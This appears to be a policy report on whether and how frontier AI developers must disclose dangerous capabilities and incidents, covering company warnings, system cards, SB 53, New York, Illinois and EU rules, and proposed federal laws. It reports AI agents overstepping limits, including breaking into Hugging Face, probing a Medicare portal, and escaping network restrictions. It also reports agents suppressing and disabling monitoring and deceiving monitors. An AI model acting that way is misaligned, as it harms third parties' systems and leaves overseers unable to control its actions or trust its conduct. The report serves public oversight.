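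Even a well-run assessment depends on the questions evaluators ask. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims, including that models haven't tried to subvert the company during internal use. This makes it hard for OpenAI to rely on vague assurances, but a danger about which it has made no claim could go unexamined.

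### Warnings in advance

Companies have given several public warnings about capabilities they expected future models to have. In June 2025, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the High level for biology. At that level, a model can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat. On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help.

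Attentive readers could have learned of the risk earlier. METR recounts that OpenAI had already reported that its o1-preview model could help experts plan a known biological attack. In February 2025, OpenAI said in a system card that another model, called deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It issued a statement meant for the general public four months later.

OpenAI's cybersecurity warning in December 2025 included results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a tester hides a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to break in to find it. GPT-5 had solved 27% of them in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as if each new model could reach the High level. Eight months later, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level above High.

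This is roughly what a warning based on a capability trend should look like, because OpenAI gave a measurement, the direction of the trend and advice. However, GPT-5 is a general model and Codex-Max specializes in programming, so part of the jump may come from that difference. Both models were also already public, so outsiders could largely have obtained the results themselves. OpenAI's interpretation was useful, but less valuable than news of a model that nobody else can test.

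In June 2026, Anthropic drew more on private knowledge. *When AI builds itself* included records of the company's own code. It also reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months, a trend anyone could check. If this trend held, Anthropic wrote, AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. The forecast is of little use to a hospital but quite useful to a legislator deciding whether to regulate automated research, and anyone can check it by the end of 2027.

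On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had helped develop an algorithm that bears on lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics underlying two major new encryption standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that experts noted the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Forming the group was about the right response to a weakness that nobody could yet exploit, and it was possible only because Anthropic disclosed the weakness at that stage.

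Anthropic may not have chosen the timing freely. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* mentions speculation in the preceding days that AI models had made mathematical breakthroughs of this kind, and Reuters reported on the same Monday that Anthropic was planning an announcement. The company may have published because it thought people should know, or because they were about to find out anyway.

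OpenAI recently published its own trend, the perplexity of its successive models. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent sign. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the drawbacks, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. Values from different companies are hard to compare, and perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI also calculated the values on internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

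The frameworks did not clearly require any of these warnings. The companies gave them voluntarily, and the warnings were mostly more useful than what the frameworks do require.

### System cards, late and missing

Companies have not consistently kept the promise to publish a report with each release. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short form of system card, on 16 April. For those 22 days, as Transformer points out, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April with no system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish a card until August.

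Whether Google and OpenAI broke their commitments is disputed. Transformer notes the argument that the 2023 commitments don't specifically require companies to publish a report when they release a model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. That reading is fair because OpenAI already sold stronger models. Google's position was weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro was its most capable model, and calling a release experimental makes little difference to anyone the model could be used against.

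When Google published its safety results for the model, it warned that Gemini could reach a critical level for cybersecurity within the "next few months". The delay mattered because it gave defenders three weeks less to prepare for a capability that might be only months away.

OpenAI now documents even its lesser models. Its *Safety* page lists an addendum to the Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October 2026, and an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, dated 7 October. The company published Astra's card on the day the rollout began, and Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release generally. The companies' earlier promises probably don't account for all of this, because California has required such reports by law since January 2026. Publishing a card on time also doesn't guarantee that people will notice what matters, as maintainers of open-source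 software found when OpenAI disclosed Astra's supply-chain attacks in section 8.8.

### How the incidents came out

Incidents in testing show how quickly companies disclose their own mistakes, which system cards can't show. In the table, "by" before a date means that something happened on or before that date.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer found out | Those affected learned | Public learned | First revealed by |
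|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent probed a Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI |

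The American government, which runs the Medicare health insurance programme, learned about the portal 84 days after the event. That delay includes the time OpenAI took to notice and the time it then took to tell anyone. If OpenAI noticed only on 9 September, it told the government within a day, and the fault lies with its monitoring. If it noticed in June, it kept quiet for most of the summer. Only the second case would be a failure to warn in the ordinary sense, but the first would still be worrying, because a company whose agents can reach other people's computers ought to know which ones they have accessed.

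Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, and announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" the next day. But Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack first and had disclosed it without OpenAI's help. The case therefore lacks the usual reason for a duty to warn, which is that the developer knows first.

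California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and meanwhile assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls. OpenAI says that it has since made an extensive and transparent effort to understand such behaviour, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

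The latest incident in the table became public the fastest. OpenAI disclosed within five days that a model in training had got around its network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By September, OpenAI was watching closely and knew that others were too, so the faster disclosure may owe as much to the July scandal as to any policy.

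OpenAI's candour has also been used against it. Early in October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta then used that report in his lawsuit. A state should be free to act on what a company admits, but other companies will have noticed that OpenAI's own words ended up in the complaint.

### Scoring the companies

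Two groups of researchers have tried to grade companies systematically. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In December 2025 they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a percentage, quotations and their reasons. If s(i,k) is company i's score on criterion k and w(k) is the criterion's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, the company's total is

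S(i) = Σ w(k) × s(i,k)

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best score on every criterion:

C = Σ w(k) × max s(i,k)

The ceiling is the total a company would get by matching the highest score any company earned on each criterion. If there were only two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 60% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%, each would total 30%, but the ceiling would be 60%. The actual ceiling was 54%. A company could therefore have scored three times the median by copying promises that competitors had already made, which counts against the excuse that better promises are impractical.

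Companies scored lowest on the commitments that a duty to warn would most depend on. Most scored near zero on committing to look for dangers that nobody had identified in advance, and all scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate. A company that hasn't said how much risk is too much can easily decide that a particular danger isn't worth disclosing.

The percentages deserve less weight than the comparisons. SaferAI's staff helped write the scheme on which the criteria are based, and scoring involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that earned the top score.

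The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led from Stanford University, measures what companies disclose about their models. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Only part of this large fall reflects companies disclosing less, because the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies. The index also covers much that has little to do with danger, such as the sources of training data and how customers use a model. IBM's score, for example, reflects its unusual openness, but the company doesn't build the most capable models and has few dangerous capabilities to report. A frontier developer could gain many points by describing its data and still tell nobody about a new way to attack hospitals.

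### The cases nobody has heard of

*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed attacks, and many of the cases may have been trivial. The public knows the details of only a few, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it chose the right ones to publish.

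A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will look worse if it reports them honestly, so a high count isn't necessarily a bad sign. Every row of the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer with no row may have had fewer incidents, monitored less closely or been less willing to disclose what it found, and the public record doesn't show which.

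Judging from a handful of cases, companies have been fairly willing to say where capabilities are heading. But when the news concerned their own conduct or a particular unreleased model, someone outside the company often reported part of it first. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did. In November, the Axios reporter Madison Mills revealed that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei confirmed some of her reporting days later, when he disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. Anthropic's report of the three break-ins and OpenAI's report on its disabled monitoring are exceptions.

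Outsiders with access have narrowed the gap but not closed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report. METR also expected Anthropic to change the public text in response to the review, so readers would benefit from an argument they hadn't seen.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but it is more credible than the same assurance from the companies would be. It covers only what METR saw in one month at four developers that had agreed to take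 part.

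## Disclosure laws for frontier developers

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to make some of the disclosures they had previously only promised. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them require more disclosure about models a company sells than about models it keeps internal. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may have to report it confidentially to a state office, but none of these laws requires it to tell the public.

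### Who has to report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the pattern for the other two state laws. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A common estimate of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

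Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

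The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
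3. escaping the control of its developer or user.

Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. These lighter requirements are reasonable for a company well behind the leaders. They are less reasonable for a well-funded start-up that uses its most powerful model only for research, since it counts as smaller only because it has nothing to sell and therefore little revenue.

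New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, closely follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

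Illinois became the third state with a disclosure law for frontier developers on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and the developer's own framework, but doesn't have to repeat the developer's tests. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether this would exclude a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

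The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers send disclosures directly to regulators under the European rules, while California has them post their reports on their own websites.

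| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Companies that put models above about 10^25 operations on the EU market |
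| Release of a model | Public report by the day of release | As in California | As in California | Report to the AI Office by release; public summary only where needed to deal with a risk |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the state's emergency management agency | No regular report on models used only internally |
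| Serious incident | To the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | As in California | As in California | Public summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
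| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The deadlines for reporting incidents to it and the rules on redaction come from the EU's Code of Practice for these models, so a company that hasn't signed the code has to meet the AI Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay".

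For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If an honest report would cost the company $10 million in lost business, it would save money by breaking California's law once, even if the state were certain to catch it. Being caught would still be embarrassing, and penalties for several violations could add up. California's maximum was $10 million before amendments cut it to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

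All three states let the developer decide initially what to redact. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the original for five years. From 2028, the auditor in Illinois can check whether the stated reason was genuine.

### A threshold crossed in private

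Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer finds that a model it uses only internally has crossed the bioweapons threshold in the company's safety framework. The model can now give a person with basic training serious help in making a known pathogen. The company has staff in all three states who use the model for research, and it has no plans to release it.

California doesn't require a public report, because that duty applies only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, and giving it to outside testers doesn't count. The finding isn't a reportable incident either, since nothing has gone wrong. But the developer has to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months, though it can set another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, if it sent the last summary on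 28 February, the office may hear nothing until the end of May.

The office must limit access to people who need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to the summary, so a journalist can't obtain it.

A lawyer might argue that the developer doesn't have to report even this much. Learning what the model can do isn't the same as assessing the risk from using it, and the company's own engineers are unlikely to build a weapon. Theft is a more realistic danger, but the summary has to cover only risk from use, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists storing a model separately from using it. Regulators would be unlikely to accept this argument, given the law's purpose, but the wording allows it.

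New York's deadline is also three months, but there the office must agree to any other schedule. The office belongs to a financial regulator, which will presumably have few specialists in dangerous pathogens, but it can pass the summary to government bodies that have them. California's law expressly lets officials forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the federal government, but doesn't mention forwarding these summaries.

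The timing in Illinois is a little less certain. The law sets a 2028 starting date only for the framework and the audit, and Wilson Sonsini reads most of the other provisions as taking effect on 1 January 2027. On that reading, the state agency should also get its summary within three months. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only a state disclosure requirement and whistleblower duties as starting in 2027.

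In Europe, a developer that uses a model only internally probably has to report nothing. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps build the company's next commercial product might not fit that exception, which could lead to a dispute. If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would pass the threshold for computing power. The notice would concern the model's size and could arrive long before anyone had tested the model's knowledge of pathogens.

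The developer therefore doesn't have to tell the public anything under any of the four laws. By the end of May, up to three state offices may have a confidential summary. If the developer changes its mind and releases the model on 1 September, it must publish a summary of its assessment by that day, six months after the discovery. If it never releases the model, the public may never learn about the discovery.

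Two provisions limit the company's freedom to keep quiet. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a reporter asked on 2 March whether any of the company's models had crossed the threshold, the company could refuse to answer, but it couldn't say no. Securities law gives investors similar protection, while the ban in California and New York protects everyone, although only the state can enforce it.

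The company also has to follow its own framework. If the framework promises to inform the public whenever a model crosses a threshold, the company can face a penalty for staying silent. This makes voluntary promises much more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Even before California's law took effect, Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider", which are hard to enforce. The company can't quietly weaken the wording later, because it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

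According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of models they use internally. Amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The Legislature explains in the final text that such assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety.

That is a good reason to withhold the name of the pathogen or the questions the model answered, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model has crossed the threshold. Disclosing that fact might tempt spies to steal the model, but it would teach a terrorist very little, and voters could use it. The law does not distinguish between the two kinds of information.

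New York may be able to require prompt public notice of a crossed threshold without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements. From 2028 the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, which can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. An official could mention the March discovery there in general terms, but the first report isn't due until ten months after the discovery.

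### When something has already gone wrong

The deadlines for incidents are much shorter than those for dangerous capabilities, but the three states define an incident narrowly. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
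3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three headings mostly require a death or injury. If a thief copied a model's weights without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first heading, even though the thief could now use the model without safeguards.

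The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the definition, because SB 53 was in force when it happened. Nobody is known to have been injured, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, so only the fourth heading could apply. California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted by the Associated Press, describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the agents in July did this, the attack may have been reportable. OpenAI could answer that they exploited weak barriers without deceiving anybody, in which case even this notorious attack may have fallen outside the law's definition.

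OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts fits the fourth heading better. Even under that heading, OpenAI would have to report the discovery only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI makes the initial judgement. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one in either case.

The European Code is broader. Its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a covered model, even if no one is hurt.

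California's 15-day deadline would have made little difference to how soon the public heard about the Hugging Face incident. Counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the deadline would have fallen on 4 August, but OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. A deadline matters more when the victim has not already gone public. From January 2027, officials will publish or pass on some of what they learn, but California's yearly report to the legislature and the governor will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents.

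### Enforcement so far

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the claim is correct, OpenAI may have broken the law both by leaving required summaries out of its release reports and by not following its own framework. A developer might reply that its system card contained the necessary information under another heading.

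The Midas Project can't take its accusation to court, because only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. New York and Illinois also reserve enforcement for their attorneys general. A hospital harmed because a developer hid a danger would have to rely on general tort law.

Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said AI companies have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks.

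Bonta's lawsuit in November relied on older law. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides only for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a prosecutor reason to use other laws. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those in other laws. But as the press describes the suit, it doesn't depend on the assessments that the Midas Project says are missing, so it may leave that question open.

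Bonta also admitted in the complaint, awkwardly for supporters of SB 53, that after more than ten months of mandatory reporting, the extent of OpenAI's violations and the risk of future harm were unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He had reason to put this strongly because he was arguing a case. Still, if the state's chief enforcer doesn't know how dangerous the situation is, he can't have learned very much from the confidential reports.

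In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of the law, which it had originally opposed. The change of position came a month after the Hugging Face attack. It may be sincere, and it may also reflect that a company already under investigation has less to lose from stricter rules than its competitors do.

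*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. It treats the law as an answer to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in bad policies, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check their claims.

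On this view, it would be unfair to dismiss SB 53 because it doesn't yet provide public warnings, but the evidence has to reach the people who write later laws. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to find better ways to evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

SB 53 handles the danger of AI speeding up a company's own research poorly. Legislators would want to know early if this were happening, as METR found it was at Anthropic. But faster research isn't itself one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk. A developer has to assess it only if it makes one of those risks more likely, for example by leading to models that people can no longer control. The developer could reasonably decide that this wouldn't happen soon and leave the faster research out of its summary.

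Carnegie's contributors know the subject well, and some now have a stake in it. Since working on the report, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its conclusions wrong.

California can fairly easily update the definitions that determine which developers and models its law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year thereafter, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered. At present they often can't, because only the developer knows how much computing power it used on a model nobody else has seen. A developer also decides for itself whether it owes the state a report, which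 works badly when the company doesn't want to report.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires frontier developers to disclose dangerous capabilities. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This requirement would cover OpenAI's agents when they switched off monitoring. Companies would have to report such behaviour even if no one was hurt, which would improve on the states' definition of an incident.

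It might not cover the bioweapons discovery, though. A reporting law that covers only bad behaviour would miss that case, because the model hasn't misbehaved and may be perfectly obedient. The model is dangerous because it would help the wrong person as competently as it helps the company's researchers.

Some senators prefer a duty of care. Under one proposal, Merken and Scarcella report, the secretary of commerce could seek evidence that companies were taking precautions to prevent harm. An official who knew about the March discovery could ask what the company was doing to prevent the model's theft. But this power is least useful when only the company knows about a discovery, because officials would not know to ask about it.

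The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would set up a testing programme for advanced models in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over information on request, and couldn't release a model without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The government would learn far more than it does now, but the public would still depend on officials to pass on any warning.

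Anthropic's proposed framework gives the public a larger role, since developers would have to publish the results of their tests for catastrophic risks. Congress would have to decide whether a company must publish results for a model it never intends to release, and whether the framework would have helped in March depends on that decision. A federal law without this requirement would leave the same gap as the state laws, but nationwide.

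### Whether Congress should override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The debate in AI policy is mostly about federal ceilings.

There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. AI companies sell the same models everywhere, and fifty different reporting systems would be expensive without making anyone much safer. A federal agency could also make better use of a report about a bioweapons discovery, because it can consult intelligence services and scientists with security clearances, while New York's financial regulator would need outside help.

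So far the burden of complying with different state laws seems modest. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised and says they amount in practice to a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Each state can also designate a federal rule on incidents that companies may follow instead of its own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. In Illinois, the federal rule would have to include comparable independent audits.

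California and Illinois both prevent their cities and counties from writing separate rules on the same subject, so they accept the argument for uniformity within their own borders.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress and the executive branch. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules remain in force unless a court, Congress or an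 agency with the necessary powers displaces them.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed the federal government's "first, second, and third attempts" to prevent state regulation, according to the California Department of Justice. In September, he also joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. These positions are consistent if Congress sets minimum standards and lets states go further.

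The worst outcome for a duty to warn would be a federal law that overrides state disclosure requirements without imposing its own. The three state offices that might learn about the March discovery would have no right to be told, and no federal office would take their place. The choice is harder if the federal law requires prompt public notice of crossed thresholds. People would be better informed than they are under the state laws, but states could no longer experiment with stricter rules.

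Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Trump sees no need for new rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses, whichever party controls them after the midterm elections. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The present Congress ends two days later, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed.

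## Choosing the terms of a disclosure rule

At most, a developer whose internal model can help a novice make a pathogen has to tell three state offices. A law that went further would have to specify when the duty to disclose begins, what the developer must disclose, who receives the disclosure first and who checks it. Companies that adopted a voluntary norm would face the same choices, though nobody could force them to follow it.

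### When the duty begins

Most current rules apply when a company releases a model. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) recommended this timing for system cards. It is practical because anyone can see that a model has come out and check whether a report came with it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks release is the wrong trigger for disclosure. Developers are usually in a hurry to release a model, so if they have to finish a report first, staff will rush it and do it badly. The report also comes late, because employees have probably been using the model for some time and someone could already have stolen it. Greenblatt also worries that tying every requirement to release will lead people to act as if unreleased models were harmless. And the rule doesn't cover models that a company keeps for itself, which outsiders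 know least about.

A law could instead start the duty when a company first uses a model internally. Greenblatt thinks this would make the rush worse. The date of first use would also be hard to identify, since staff often use a model while the company is still training it.

A capability threshold is the most natural trigger for a warning, because the duty then begins when the danger appears. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared METR's findings with Anthropic's safety framework in November and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, said only that Anthropic would publish its own view in the coming weeks. If a duty to warn had depended on Anthropic's view, the company could have postponed the duty by delaying its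 answer. A rule can avoid much of this delay by applying as soon as tests leave the matter unclear, though it would also cause more false alarms.

Greenblatt would also cover any model that is well ahead of the public ones and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. That lead is hard to measure. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can replace its researchers, the unreleased Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points but the older Mythos Preview by only 8. A rule that applied at a lead of 10 points would have covered Model 2 only if the company chose Mythos 5 for the comparison. Points also understate a lead near the top of a scale. A model that scores 98% is only 8 points ahead of one that scores 90%, but it fails a fifth as often.

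Greenblatt's first choice is a fixed calendar, with a report every quarter. A company can't avoid the deadline by delaying a release or arguing about a threshold. The US Department of Commerce proposed a version of this in September 2024. According to AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, companies would have sent quarterly notices about their largest training runs, and quarterly confirmations when they had nothing to report. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) adds that the government could have obtained red-teaming results. The confirmations are a good idea because a company that hides something would have to make a false statement instead of keeping quiet.

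The weakness of a calendar is that the figures grow old. Suppose that a developer reports every three months and needs one month to write each report. Just before the next report appears, the public's figures are four months old. If the measured capability doubles every k months, its true level is by then

2^(4/k)

times the published one. If k is four, which is roughly the rate Anthropic gave for the length of tasks AI can complete, the true level is twice the published level. If k fell to two, it would be four times as high. Greenblatt accepts that a calendar uses tests of an earlier model as evidence about a later one, and that this is reasonable only while progress is fairly slow and steady.

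The best rule would probably require reports on a fixed schedule, plus prompt disclosure of any news that crosses a threshold of urgency. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) combines the two. It comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier developers. The proposal follows the SEC's system, which requires quarterly reports and urgent filings within four business days.

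### What the developer discloses

Charnock and colleagues make the most specific proposal about content. They divide what developers should disclose about internally deployed models into four categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; sudden gains in areas such as cyberattack; share of the computing power for running models internally that goes to these models |
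| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Who has access; forbidden uses; what the company does when a model behaves worryingly |

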